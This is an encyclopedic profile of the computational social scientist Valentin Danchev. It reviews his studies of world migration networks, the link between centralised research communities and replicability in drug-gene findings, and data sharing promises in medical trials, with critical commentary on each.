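# Valentin Danchev: career and research on migration networks, replication, data sharing and AI data governance

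## Who is Valentin Danchev, and how did a study of world migration begin this career?

Valentin Danchev is a Senior Lecturer in Business Analytics at Queen Mary University of London and a computational social scientist, which means he uses large data sets to study society. He earned a doctorate at Oxford on migration between countries, moved to Chicago and Stanford to study whether scientific findings hold up, and has since worked on how data is handled, including the text that developers use to train AI systems. Much of this work relies on network analysis, which treats a system as a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). The nodes were countries in his doctoral research, and scientific papers and the people who wrote them in a later study.

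Most of Danchev's work after Oxford is in metascience, or meta-research, the study of how researchers do, report and check their work. Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and code, while replication means testing a published claim with new data. A result can be reproducible but fail to replicate, because rerunning the code on a biased sample gives the same biased answer.

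### The career in order

Danchev's website lists an MA in Sociological Research from the University of Essex (2010) and a DPhil, or doctorate, in Development Studies from Oxford (2015). He wrote his thesis at the Oxford Department of International Development and St Antony's College, with one supervisor from the Mathematical Institute and one from Social and Cultural Anthropology. *Valentin Danchev, DPhil*, a profile at the University of California, San Francisco, also mentions a tie to the Mathematical Institute's network science group.

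Danchev then held postdoctoral posts at the University of Chicago and the Stanford University School of Medicine. His profiles give no months for either post, so the dates here come from the addresses on his papers. He was at Chicago by March 2016, when *Heterogeneity of Global and Local Connectivity in Spatial Network Structures* (Danchev and Porter, 2016) listed its Department of Sociology as his second address, after Oxford. He had added Stanford by July 2019, when *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019), a study of published claims about drugs and genes, listed both universities. His Stanford address was the Meta-Research Innovation Center (METRICS). *Researching Research* (Akst) described it at its launch as a $6 million centre under the professors of medicine John Ioannidis and Steven Goodman.

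Danchev's papers from those years list only the Department of Sociology as his affiliation, and none of his profiles mentions Chicago's Knowledge Lab, which his co-author James Evans directs (Knowledge Lab, *Team*).

Danchev had moved back to Essex by January 2021. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021), a study of whether medical researchers share trial data as promised, gives Stanford addresses with a note that Danchev was now in the Essex sociology department. He was Lecturer in Computational Social Science there, according to PyData's *Valentin Danchev*, a conference profile from October 2021. On 13 January 2022 he announced a fellowship of the Software Sustainability Institute, a British body that promotes better research software, and the institute's *Fellow Detail* confirms the year. He joined Queen Mary as a Lecturer on 12 September 2022. The university's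 staff page, Queen Mary University of London's *Dr Valentin Danchev*, still listed him as a Lecturer in March 2025, but a later version lists him as a Senior Lecturer and includes a preprint from 2025.

At Oxford, Danchev's main collaborator was the mathematician Mason Porter, who later moved to the University of California, Los Angeles. At Chicago he worked with Evans, a sociologist, and Andrey Rzhetsky, who works in medicine and genetics. His co-authors on the Stanford papers included Ioannidis, Goodman, Yan Min, John Borghi and Mike Baiocchi. At Essex he taught and did research with the doctoral student Hamid Nejadghorban. Since 2022 he has also published on data governance and data science practice with Yacine Jernite, a fellow author on BigScience, the workshop that built the language model BLOOM.

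### Regional or global?

Migration scholars had long disagreed about the pattern of migration between countries. One camp held that people mostly move within their own part of the world, because distance makes moving more expensive and information harder to get. By one estimate, about 80 percent of movement in the developing world goes to a neighbouring country, as from Bangladesh to India, and DeWaard and colleagues had described migration systems in Europe as "more or less geographically discrete". The other camp held that this pattern broke down in the 1970s, as cheaper travel and a more connected world economy linked distant countries. The anthropologist Steven Vertovec wrote of a shift from large numbers moving between particular places to "small numbers moving from many places to many places".

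In *Neither global nor local*, Danchev and Porter (2018) compared the two views using worldwide data. Earlier studies had also used network methods. Two from 2013, by Davis and colleagues and by Fagiolo and Mastrorillo, found migration growing more interconnected, while Abel and colleagues found it "geographically concentrated". Danchev and Porter objected that the earlier work grouped countries by the number of migrants alone and ignored where the countries were. Neighbouring countries exchange many migrants simply because they are close, so a method that ignores distance tends to group countries by world region.

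### Countries as nodes

The data came from the Global Bilateral Migration Database, which Özden and colleagues compiled from national censuses and population registers. It covers 226 countries and territories and gives the number of people born in country *i* who lived in country *j* in 1960, 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. These numbers are stocks (people living abroad at the time of the count) rather than flows (people who move in a given period).

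Each country is a node, and an edge runs from *i* to *j* if people from *i* live in *j*. Each edge has a direction, to distinguish Turks in Germany from Germans in Turkey, and a weight equal to the number of migrants. A country's degree is the number of its edges, and its strength is their total weight, which can be counted separately for emigrants and immigrants. Danchev and Porter stacked the five census years as layers and linked each country to itself in the next layer, which favours lasting groups over those that come and go.

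They then looked for network communities. A network community is a group of nodes more densely linked to each other than a stated baseline predicts, so here it is a group of countries. The standard way to find communities is to maximise a score called modularity:

Q = (1/2W) Σ [Wᵢⱼ − γPᵢⱼ] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Wᵢⱼ is the actual number of migrants from *i* living in *j*, and Pᵢⱼ is the number expected under the baseline. δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) equals 1 if the two countries are in the same community and 0 otherwise, so only pairs inside a community count. The sum runs over all pairs, and dividing by 2W, the total of all the weights, keeps Q between −1 and 1. γ sets how fine the division is, and the paper uses the usual value of 1. A good division groups countries with more migrants between them than expected, so the result depends on the baseline.

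Danchev and Porter used two baselines. The first, from Leicht and Newman, ignores distance: it multiplies the emigrants of *i* by the immigrants of *j* and divides by all the migrants in the network. The second extends a model by Expert and colleagues:

Pᵢⱼ = Nᵢ(out) × Nⱼ(in) × f(dᵢⱼ)

The two N terms are again total emigrants and total immigrants, and f is a distance factor derived from the data. To calculate f, one sorts all pairs of countries by distance into bins 500 km wide. For each bin, f is the total number of actual migrants divided by the sum of the products of the N terms.

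In an invented example, the network holds 1,000 migrants. Country A sends out 100 of them, and countries B and C each take in 200. The first baseline predicts 100 × 200 / 1,000 = 20 migrants from A in B, and the same in C. B is next door to A and has 40 of them, 20 more than predicted, so the score rises if A and B share a community. C is on another continent and has 15, five fewer than predicted, so the score falls if A and C share one. If the baseline allows for distance, with f at 0.003 for near pairs and 0.0004 for far ones, it predicts 60 migrants from A in B and 8 in C. B's 40 migrants are now 20 fewer than predicted and C's 15 are 7 more, so the score rises if A shares a community with C and falls if it shares one with B.

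### Two maps of the same world

Using the first baseline, Danchev and Porter found eight communities in 1960. More than half were regional, including groups around India, China and the former Soviet Union. Two followed old colonial ties, such as those between France and North Africa. The largest joined North America, Australia and New Zealand to much of Europe. By 2000, every European country except the United Kingdom was in a single community with North African countries. The United Kingdom was grouped with Australia, New Zealand and part of south-east Africa.

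The second baseline produced a nearly opposite picture of Europe. The continent split into small communities of countries that often did not border one another, and nearly all European countries belonged to communities that extended to other continents. Poland, for instance, moved from Germany's community to one around France.

Some of the break-up of Europe on the second map comes from the choice of baseline. Danchev and Porter acknowledge that taking out the effect of distance "leads naturally to spatially-fragmented communities". They defend the map by arguing that it agrees better with the historical literature, which describes origins and destinations in Europe becoming more varied after 1980. That defence is reasonable, but it relies on the same literature whose disagreements the maps were meant to help settle.

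The trend over time is on firmer ground, because it appears with both baselines. To measure it Danchev and Porter used the E–I index, which compares external with internal links:

E–I = (external − internal) / (external + internal)

The index runs from −1, when no migrants cross a community's border, to +1, when all of them do. If 20 cross and 80 stay inside, it is (20 − 80) / (20 + 80) = −0.6. For the whole network, the index rose from −0.59 in 1960 to −0.50 in 2000 with the first baseline. With the second, which allows for distance, it rose roughly three times as much, from −0.66 to −0.36. The share of migrants who crossed community borders rose from about 20 to 25 percent with the first baseline and from 17 to 32 percent with the second. The first result is almost exactly what Davis and colleagues had found using communities that ignored distance, where the share of migrants who stayed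 inside fell from 80 to 75 percent.

Official regions contained migration less well than either set of communities. Danchev and Porter computed the same index for United Nations regions, such as Northern Europe, and found that more migrants crossed regional borders than stayed within them throughout the period. In 1960 most migrants stayed within their continent, but by 2000 about as many left it as stayed.

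### Global, local and glocal

An average for the whole network can hide large differences between its parts, so Danchev and Porter also calculated three E–I indices for each community. The first uses the number of migrants, and the second uses the distance between two countries multiplied by the number of migrants who covered it. The third uses neighbourhood overlap, which is the share of all the countries linked to either of two countries that are linked to both. If two countries have ten such partners between them and four in common, the overlap is 0.4. The idea goes back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who argued in 1973 that strong ties tend to sit inside tight clusters and that weak ties bridge them.

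Danchev and Porter pooled the communities from all five census years, left out those with only one or two countries, and used a clustering method to sort the remaining 27 into three types. They note that four or five types would also have been workable.

| Type in the 2018 paper | Nearest type in the thesis | Cases | Where they are | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Cave | 4 | Around Russia, before 2000 | Strong, short links that stay inside |
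| Glocal | Bi-regional | 15 | India, China, much of Europe before 2000; the Gulf states with South Asia | Strong links between two particular regions |
| Global | Bridging | 8 | Around the United States; France, Germany and Britain in 2000 | Long links that lead to many other communities |

The older names come from the thesis *Spatial network structures of world migration* (Danchev, 2015), and the 2016 preprint with Porter also uses them. Unlike the journal article, the thesis also examined what produces each type. It tested mechanisms such as shared language, distance and the tendency of countries with a common partner to exchange migrants with each other, and found that the types arise from significantly different mechanisms.

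Danchev and Porter compared 1960–1970 with 1990–2000 and found that global communities had become more outward-looking on all three measures, while local and glocal communities showed no significant change. They described the growth in worldwide connection as "in fact local" because it happened in only some parts of the network. They read this as support for globalisation sceptics such as Hirst and Thompson, who had argued that globalisation widens the gap between people who can move anywhere and people who can move only nearby.

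That conclusion is weaker for the local type than the paper implies. Russia can belong to only one community per census, so the four local cases are one grouping counted at four dates, and without 1980 the comparison is two cases against one. Borders are also a problem, because Özden and colleagues applied the list of countries from 2000 to the whole period to keep the data comparable. A Russian who had settled in Kazakhstan by 1960 therefore counts as an international migrant, although both places then belonged to the Soviet Union. The clearest example of a closed migration region was a single state for most of the period.

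The apparent stability of the glocal type also needs careful interpretation. The communities around France and Germany were glocal before 2000 and global in 2000. Because the communities that opened up most had left the glocal category by the end of the period, those that remained were bound to look stable. The broad finding that connection grew unevenly still holds, and the changed position of France and Germany is fairly good evidence for it.

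### What the authors concede

Danchev and Porter acknowledge that stock data at ten-year intervals miss migration that begins and ends between censuses, and do not distinguish between workers, students and refugees. They accept these limits because stocks capture the lasting results of migration, which they wanted to map.

The study measures distances between capital cities, which overstates how far apart large countries are. Washington and Mexico City are about 3,000 km apart, even though the United States and Mexico share a border. A baseline with 500 km bins therefore predicts few migrants between the two countries, and one of the world's best-known cases of migration between neighbours exceeds that prediction. Better measures existed, but they lacked figures for many of the 226 countries and territories.

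Modularity can overlook small communities, and very different divisions of the same network can score almost equally well. No practical method is sure to find the highest-scoring division. Danchev and Porter ran the search 100 times for each baseline, counted how often each pair of countries landed in the same community, and used the groups that kept recurring. This guards against reporting a chance result, but it doesn't show that the recurring groups are correct.

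The paper's most serious concession, made in a footnote, is that removing the effect of distance reveals social and economic ties only if those ties are more or less unrelated to distance. Often they are related, since neighbours tend to share languages and histories, and the paper notes that France's colonial ties to North Africa coincide with geographic closeness. In such cases the baseline removes part of the social pattern along with the geography.

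### From censuses to phones

Danchev and Porter returned to the subject in *Migration networks* (Danchev and Porter, 2021), a handbook chapter that Edward Elgar published in December 2021 in a volume edited by Marie McAuliffe. The preprint (Danchev and Porter, 2020) reviews the field and discusses what location data from phones and websites could add to it. Census figures arrive late, and national totals are coarse. For example, more than 95 percent of the Bangladeshis in Britain in the mid-1980s came from particular villages around Sylhet, and a network that treats Bangladesh as a single node loses that detail. Other researchers had already estimated migration from Twitter posts, LinkedIn careers and Google searches, and one group had used Facebook's advertising platform to count people in 119 destination countries who had once lived elsewhere, but hardly anyone had built networks from such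 data.

The chapter is cautious about the prospect. A platform's users do not represent a population, and many countries have little or no data. Privacy is harder to protect in a network than in an ordinary table because the links between records can help identify a person. Companies also own much of the data and seldom let outsiders reuse them, so nobody else can rerun the analysis or check the result. Danchev and Porter pointed to schemes that give researchers secure access to company data as one solution. By the time the preprint appeared in February 2020, Danchev was at Stanford and worked mainly on checking other people's results.

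## Do tightly connected groups of scientists publish less reliable findings?

At Chicago, Danchev moved from studying migrants to studying scientific papers. With Rzhetsky and Evans, he asked whether a claim is more trustworthy when confirmed by separate teams than by one group of frequent collaborators. There was reason to expect so, because in computer simulations misleading early results spread more easily through a densely connected network of scientists, and Becker and colleagues had found in a 2017 experiment that groups made worse estimates when a few central members dominated. Testing the idea on real findings is hard because repeating biomedical experiments is expensive and does little for a scientist's career. Danchev and colleagues instead used experiments that robots had already run, and published the results in the journal eLife in July 2019.

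### Matching papers to robots

The published claims came from the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, whose curators record findings about chemicals and genes from journal articles. They have recorded, for example, that benzo(a)pyrene lowers the expression of the gene SLC22A3, meaning that cells exposed to the chemical make less of that gene's messenger RNA. In June 2016 the database held more than 1.26 million claims. Danchev and colleagues kept the 239,713 claims, from 11,754 articles, that a drug or other chemical raises or lowers a gene's expression in humans.

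The experiments came from LINCS L1000, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health. Robots exposed cells to thousands of compounds, using different cell types, doses and durations, and recorded how gene expression changed. The programme measured 978 genes directly and estimated the rest from those. For each pair of drug and gene, Danchev and colleagues combined all the readings into one score:

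Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

Each z measures how far expression moved from its normal level under one set of conditions, and k is the number of readings, with a median of 49 per pair. Z is positive if the drug raised expression overall and negative if it lowered it.

The two sources had 51,292 claims in common, from 3,363 articles. A claim counts as replicated if the direction of Z matches the published direction. Effect size isn't compared because the database doesn't record it. Guessing between two directions would succeed about half the time, but random pairs would agree more often if both sources contained mostly increases. To account for this, Danchev and colleagues calculated the chance rate by shuffling the L1000 scores among the claims 100,000 times and counting the matches.

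They then calculated the relative replication increase:

RRI = (observed rate − chance rate) / chance rate × 100

For the whole sample, the observed rate was 0.556 and the chance rate was 0.503, so about five more claims in every hundred matched than would be expected by chance. The published figure, calculated from unrounded rates, is 10.6 percent above the chance rate.

This result is weak partly because many effects in L1000 changed with the conditions. Only 41 percent of the drug-gene pairs, 21,181 in all, had an effect that held across cell types, doses and durations. Of the published claims about those pairs, 60.4 percent replicated, compared with 52.2 percent of the other claims. The rest of the analysis uses only the claims with a consistent effect.

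### Does support from more papers help?

Danchev and colleagues sorted the claims by their support in the literature, using a statistical model that favours claims with many supporting papers and few opposing ones. The claim counts in the table below come from the study's preprint, *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2018).

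| Support | Claims tested | Supporting papers per claim | Replication above chance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18,688 | Mostly one | 19.0% (16.9 to 21.2) |
| Moderate | 1,908 | About two | 16.2% (9.8 to 22.9) |
| High | 406 | 3.3 | 34.5% (20.2 to 50.3) |
| Very high | 136 | 6.9 | 45.5% (21.8 to 74.2) |

Another 43 claims had more papers against them than for them. They did worse than chance, though the interval for that estimate includes zero.

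The abstract of the eLife paper gives 19.0 percent for claims "reported in a single paper" and 45.5 percent for claims "reported in multiple papers". The second figure covers only the very high class, 136 claims with about seven papers each. Moderately supported claims, which make up most of those with more than one paper, did no better than single-paper claims. The rough average for the three upper classes, weighted by number of claims, is about 21 percent. A second paper therefore added no measurable benefit, which appeared only from about the third.

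The percentages are also easy to mistake for success rates. eLife's press release, *Decentralising science may lead to more reliable results*, stated that L1000 verified 45 percent of claims from multiple studies and 19 percent of claims from single studies. The actual rates were about 72 percent for the high and very high classes together and 60 percent for the low class. The paper adds to the confusion by describing the 16 and 19 percent figures, which are not success rates, as consistent with the 11 to 25 percent success rates in earlier checks of biomedical research.

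Danchev and colleagues read the rise from low to very high support as a sign of "collective correction" in science. But according to their reply to the journal's reviewers, among claims that eventually gained high or very high support, the first published finding matched L1000 72.0 percent of the time, and all the findings together matched 72.3 percent of the time. Later papers hardly changed the answer, which suggests that good claims attracted further papers more than further papers corrected bad claims.

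### Measuring who worked with whom

To study collaboration, Danchev and colleagues built a small network of papers for each claim, with edges showing how much two papers' authors overlap. They measured this overlap with the Jaccard coefficient. If two papers have five authors each and share two, they have eight different authors between them and an overlap of 2/8, or 0.25. The migration study used the same ratio to measure neighbourhood overlap, but with partner countries instead of authors.

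The independence score is 1 minus the average overlap across all pairs of papers. If a third paper shares no authors with the other two, the three pairs have overlaps of 0.25, 0 and 0, and the score is 1 − 0.25/3, or about 0.92. Danchev and colleagues calculated the same score for shared references and for shared methods, which they found by searching the papers for 3,074 technical terms.

A research community is centralised when a few authors wrote a large share of the papers on a claim. Danchev and colleagues measured this separately with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when every author wrote the same number of papers on the claim, and it rises as the numbers become more unequal. In one of their examples, a small group wrote most of the ten papers supporting a claim, while most other authors wrote only one, and the coefficient is 28.3 percent.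 In another, six papers support the claim, authorship is spread fairly evenly, and the coefficient is 12.4 percent.

The Gini coefficient, which the study uses to measure centralisation, can fail to distinguish one team from several when a claim has few papers, and most claims in this part of the study had only about two. If the same five people write both papers on a claim, the coefficient is 0 because each person has written two. It is also 0 if two separate teams write one paper each. The independence score differs between these cases, at 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

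### Centralised groups and replication

The network analysis covers 2,493 claims from 1,282 papers. Danchev and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of replication change with each measure, rescaling every measure to run from its lowest observed value to its highest. The odds of replication at the highest centralisation were 0.36 times those at the lowest (95% interval 0.27 to 0.48). For social independence, the score based on authors, the same ratio was 6.31 (4.07 to 9.79).

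The coefficients in the preprint imply that a claim had a 69 percent chance of replicating if it came from the least centralised community and a 45 percent chance if it came from the most centralised. The chance rose from 26 percent at the lowest level of social independence to 69 percent at the highest. The two low figures are oddly below the 50 percent or so that guessing would give. Errors unrelated to the true answer would still match it half the time, so sloppy work alone can't explain a rate of 26 percent. The fitted curve may exaggerate the extremes, or some close-knit groups may have studied cells in which the drug really does act differently.

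The measures overlap heavily, since people who write together also tend to share methods and references. Danchev and colleagues therefore entered all of them into one model, along with the prominence of the journals and the variability of the L1000 results. Support in the literature remained the strongest predictor, with an odds ratio of 15.3. The ratio for centralisation, the extent to which a few authors dominate the papers on a claim, moved to 0.48 (0.28 to 0.81), which is still a clear association. The ratio for social independence fell to 1.88, with an interval (0.73 to 4.88) consistent with no effect. The ratios for independent methods and independent references were close to 1, so the data give no separate support to the idea that varied methods make claims more reliable.

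These intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression counts each claim as a separate observation, but one article can report hundreds of claims, all with the same authors and methods. Two papers supplied 796 of the 2,493 claims. Danchev and colleagues reran the analysis without them and got an odds ratio for centralisation of 0.43 (0.29 to 0.65), so the result doesn't depend on those two papers. But the same problem applies to the other papers that report many claims.

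Pairs of papers on the same drug and gene agreed on the direction of the effect 98.9 percent of the time when they shared an author and 88.9 percent when they did not. Claims from overlapping teams replicated less well in L1000, so agreement among these teams is a poor guide to whether their claims are right.

These findings depend on L1000 as the benchmark, and the reviewers asked what would happen if its data were wrong. Danchev and colleagues replied that the data need not be free of error, only free of the social ties that shape published work. That answer covers random error, which would pull every group towards chance and hide differences rather than create them. But L1000 may also resemble the work of some communities more than others. If large, scattered communities tend to use the same common cell types as L1000, their claims will match it more often for reasons unrelated to who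 wrote the papers.

### From association to policy

The preprint's title attributed the problem to "big science", and its abstract described how overlapping collaborations "weaken collective understanding". The label "big science" fits badly because the average community in the network analysis had only 23.5 authors across all its papers, while the preprint's own examples of big science are the Human Genome Project and the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory.

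The eLife reviewers asked the team to remove causal wording because a third factor might explain the link. The team agreed and wrote that they used the association to "propose a causal hypothesis". They removed "Big science" from the title and, in the discussion, described centralised communities as "associated with" findings of lower replicability. But in the last sentence of the abstract they still predicted that policies fostering decentralised collaboration "will increase the robustness of scientific findings", a firmer claim than in the preprint, where they had only stressed the importance of such policies. In the press release, Danchev called for policies that promote "decentralised and non-repeated collaboration". The team acknowledged a drawback in the paper, because people who have worked together before are more productive and some projects need central organisation.

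In a blog post titled *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the abstract's prediction. He was willing to accept that claims from centralised communities replicate less well, but not that decentralising science would therefore help. Outside laboratories might prefer to work on results that generalise, in which case sound claims would attract papers from independent groups, while weak ones would stay with the groups that first made them. The correlation would then be real, but changing how scientists collaborate would not make their claims more likely to be true.

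Evans answered that outside laboratories could not "magically know" which claims are right before they start. He thought it more likely that the original groups decline to publish results that contradict their own. Danchev argued that if outsiders had avoided weak results, the papers on those results should conflict, but papers by overlapping authors almost always agree. He also accepted that outside laboratories probably do study results once they are known to generalise, and described the findings as "of associational rather than of causal nature".

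The replies don't meet the objection, because the pattern can appear even if outsiders know nothing in advance. Suppose close-knit groups publish 100 claims, of which 60 are right. Outside laboratories test all 100 but publish only the 60 confirmations. The right claims then have independent support and the wrong ones have only their original authors' support, even though the way the groups were organised made no difference. No published result contradicts the 40 wrong claims, so the test Danchev proposed can't rule this out. Both he and Evans accept that scientists often leave failed results unpublished, and the 72 percent success rate of first findings on claims that later became popular is what such selective publication would produce.

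Their own explanation may still be partly right. If scientists avoid contradicting themselves, we would expect near-total agreement within groups, and sorting could occur at the same time. But the two explanations lead to different policies. If sorting explains most of the pattern, independent confirmation is a useful sign that a claim is sound, and the remedy is to publish failed attempts. Breaking up collaborations would help only if the collaborations themselves cause the errors.

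The paper also offers evidence on whether central groups keep outsiders away. Among 295 well-supported claims, those whose first confirmation shared authors with the original paper ended up with more centralised communities than those first confirmed by others. Part of this difference is built into the measure, because when a claim's first two papers share authors, some people have already written more about it than others.

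Gelman also asked which claims replicate less often than expected if single-paper claims replicate 19 percent more often than expected and multiple-paper claims 45 percent more often. None have to, because "expected" here refers to the rate under random matching, not the average across claims. Similarly, two students can both score above 50 percent on a true-or-false test, where 50 percent is the score expected from guessing.

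### Later evidence

*Detecting signal from science* (Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2020) is the closest follow-up. It used software to extract claims that one gene raises or lowers the activity of another, and compared them with L1000 experiments. Its model for telling correct claims from incorrect ones scored 0.77 on one set of claims and 0.74 on another, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claims studied by more separate communities were more often correct, and claims dominated by one community were more often wrong, but the strongest predictor was the size of the cluster of related claims around the one being tested. The study extends the 2019 result to a new kind of claim, but the two studies share two authors and both check claims against L1000 experiments. Belikov and colleagues also state that their observational data can't support strong causal claims.

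Liang, Marriott and Purchase (2026), an unrelated team in another field, examined 86 replications of data visualisation research in a paper published in *Replication Studies* in September. Teams that shared members with the original study reported consistent results in 57.7 percent of replications and inconsistent ones in 3.8 percent, compared with 43.3 and 23.3 percent for independent teams. Liang and colleagues draw no causal conclusion, and the group with shared members is small (the percentages imply 26 studies). The results fit Danchev's finding that connected authors seldom contradict each other, but they can't show which teams were right, because visualisation research has no equivalent of L1000.

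*A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreproducibility*, a 2025 preprint by Lemaitre, Polpeka and colleagues, assessed 1,006 claims about immunity in fruit flies from papers published between 1959 and 2011. Comparing assessments like these with the papers' authorship may offer a way to test the link between close ties and reliability without relying on L1000.

Evans has since built a broader theory on the 2019 result. In *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, Duede and Evans (2024) cite it as evidence that the more scientists work together, the less their joint work adds to collective certainty. They propose a competition policy for science, under which an agency or network would advise funders on keeping important facts open to independent checks. One association in drug-gene research is weak evidence for such a general claim, though independent checks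 would be worth having even if the claim were false. Duede and Evans also warn that open science can narrow research, because everyone may settle on the same shared data and code. Danchev did not co-write that chapter, and in his next project, at Stanford, he treated shared data as a way for outsiders to check a result.

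## Do medical researchers share the data they promise to share?

At Stanford, Danchev worked in large teams that studied how medical research operates. Queen Mary University of London lists him as one of seven co-authors on *Calibrating the Scientific Ecosystem Through Meta-Research*, a 2020 review of metascience led by Tom Hardwicke. He also wrote, with 33 others, a survey of the clinical trials launched in the first 100 days of the COVID-19 pandemic. He led a study of whether outsiders can get the data behind a trial.

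A trial report usually gives summary figures, such as the average fall in blood pressure in each group. Individual-participant data are the records of each person in the trial. Outsiders can use those records to rerun the analysis, ask new questions or pool patients from several trials. But sharing them can put patients' privacy at risk, and preparing the files takes time and money. Researchers who spent years running a trial may also see competitors publish from its data before they do.

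### A rule about statements

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) is a small group of editors whose recommendations many other journals say they follow. In 2016 it proposed that trial teams release participants' records, stripped of identifying details, within six months of publishing the main results. *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing* (Naudet, Siebert and colleagues, 2021) reports that many investigators objected to the cost and the risk to patients, and that the committee retreated.

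The final rule requires a data sharing statement in every trial report that authors submit from 1 July 2018. Trials that began enrolling people on or after 1 January 2019 must also include a sharing plan in their registration. Authors must state whether they will share individual records, which ones, when, for how long, and with whom. They may answer "no", but *Data Sharing and Reproducibility*, a policy of the Canadian journal BCMJ, makes clear that they may not answer "undecided".

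### From promise to data

In *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (2021), Danchev, Min and colleagues examined the rule's first 21 months at three of the committee's member journals: JAMA, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine. They found 629 articles and excluded those that were not trial reports or were submitted before the rule began, which left 487. Two reviewers independently recorded what each article's authors promised to share, how and on what conditions, and a third settled disagreements. If authors named a repository (an archive that stores data and handles requests for them), the team checked whether the data were there as of 10 April 2020.

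In 334 of the 487 articles (68.6 percent), researchers promised to share data. They offered individual records without identifying details in 255 articles and only summary figures in three. In the other 76, they offered part of the data or did not specify what they would share.

Only two datasets, both from the same trial, were open to anyone on a journal's website. Another 89 articles named a repository, and 17 of them had data there, available only on request. The most common offer, in 143 articles, was data on request from the authors. Others directed readers to a company (78) or to a committee or research group (67), and some gave more than one route.

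| Funder | Articles | Promised to share | Named a repository | Data in the repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 45 | 40 (89%) | 22 | 7 |
| Other non-industry | 173 | 127 (73%) | 5 | 0 |
| Mixed | 83 | 53 (64%) | 16 | 3 |
| Industry | 186 | 114 (61%) | 46 | 7 |
| All | 487 | 334 (69%) | 89 | 17 |

Industry's last place is surprising, because drug companies had set up some of the main repositories. To check whether companies outside these schemes were lowering the average, Danchev and colleagues looked at members of the largest one, Clinical Study Data Request. They promised to share data from 56.8 percent of their trials, about the same as for industry as a whole. NIH-funded trials also had the best record of depositing data, but the numbers are small and the differences between funders could easily be due to chance (P = 0.32).

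Of the 334 promises, 158 (47.3 percent) came with an embargo, a period in which the trial team keeps the data to itself. The embargo lasted up to a year in 81 articles, between one and two years in 39, and longer in 15, and its length was unspecified in the other 23. About 11 percent of the promises also depended on regulators approving the product first, and almost all of those came from industry-funded trials.

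Of the 153 articles that stated that data would not be shared, 83 gave no reason. Only 15 cited privacy, a central worry in the debate over the rule. Fourteen described the data as proprietary, 13 cited ongoing research, four cited pending regulatory approval and two cited time and cost.

In another 34 of the refusals, authors added that the data might be available on request, which is close to what many of the articles promising data offered. The 68.6 percent figure therefore depends partly on how authors chose to answer a yes-or-no question, not only on how willing they were to share.

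### How wide is the gap?

Danchev and colleagues concluded that there is "a wide gap between declared and actual sharing". They counted two open datasets out of 334 promises (0.6 percent), but this is not the share of promises that researchers kept, because most articles had promised access on request, not open files. The only way to test such a promise is to request the data, and the team reports no requests to authors, committees or companies. It acknowledges that it could readily compare promises with practice only for repositories.

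That leaves out most of the promises, since 245 of the 334 articles named no repository. The proportion left out is highest for trials funded by charities, foundations and public bodies outside the United States. Of the 127 articles on these trials that promised data, 96 offered them on request to the authors and only five named a repository.

Even the repository check came soon after publication. The sample includes articles published as late as 4 April 2020, six days before the cut-off, and the oldest were less than two years old. The abstract attributes the missing deposits "mostly" to embargoes and regulatory approval, but only 37 of the 72 articles with missing data (51 percent) had set either condition. If those 37 are left out, 17 of the remaining 52 articles had data in place, or about a third, which is still poor but much better than 0.6 percent. Some of the other 35 may have needed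 only a few more weeks, but the team did not compare older articles with newer ones.

Gabelica and colleagues requested data from 1,792 publications whose authors had said they would share it on reasonable request. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* reports that 93.1 percent refused or never answered, and 6.9 percent supplied usable data. Nature covered the Gabelica study in June 2022 under the headline "Many researchers say they'll share data — but don't", and Queen Mary lists the article among its press coverage of Danchev.

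Requests for data from surgical trials went no better. For *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, researchers requested data from 130 trials, half published before the editors' rule and half after. They obtained data for two trials from each half. Only five teams had promised in their reports to share data on request, and none of them replied. Of the 19 teams that replied but had published no data sharing statement, 11 refused and four agreed but never sent anything. The other four seem to have supplied all four datasets.

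Given these results, many of the untested promises in Danchev's sample would probably also have failed. The results don't show how many, because large trials in leading journals often have a company or a formal committee to handle requests, while a small surgical trial may depend on one busy doctor to answer them.

Danchev and colleagues also acknowledge that they covered only three journals, and that two datasets from one trial were too few to show whether shared data are usable. They considered whether several articles from one trial might distort the results, citing Danchev's eLife study on how shared authorship makes papers less independent. When they counted each such group as one article, the sample fell to 474, and the proportion that promised to share data barely changed, at 68.8 percent. They did not examine wider links between trials through common authors or institutions.

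### The case for enforcement

Danchev and colleagues proposed ways to make promises to share data easier to check. Journals could require a permanent link to the dataset or to a request form, and replace free wording with standard choices for embargoes and conditions of access. Authors could register a dataset with a repository by the time they publish, with a dated plan for releasing the data. The team also suggested rewarding researchers who share, through funding and formal credit as data authors, and "possibly" making sharing compulsory. They wanted journals to consider extending the rule to observational studies, in which researchers analyse patients without assigning treatments. The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine had each recently retracted a prominent observational study because of doubts about its data.

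Naudet and colleagues went further in PLOS Medicine in October 2021, calling the editors' policy "currently inadequate" and using a series of audits to show how unevenly journals applied it. Danchev was the seventh of 12 authors, so the argument is more the group's than his.

In a random sample of 100 trial reports from 2019 in the committee's 14 member journals, 98 had a data sharing statement and 77 stated an intention to share data. A second sample of 100 reports came from affiliated journals, which say they follow the committee's recommendations, and was limited to journals with a data sharing policy. In that sample, 25 reports had a statement and 22 stated an intention to share. Among 489 affiliated journals, 30 percent had their own explicit policy, and most of those policies were less demanding than the committee's. Another 56 percent only referred authors to the committee's requirements,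 and 14 percent did not mention data sharing.

Industry ranked last among funders in Danchev's study of the three leading journals, but a 2019 survey of registered trials whose funders had data sharing policies found an intention to share data in 59 percent of commercially funded trials and only 12 percent of the others. Neither sample therefore supports a general claim about which funders are more open.

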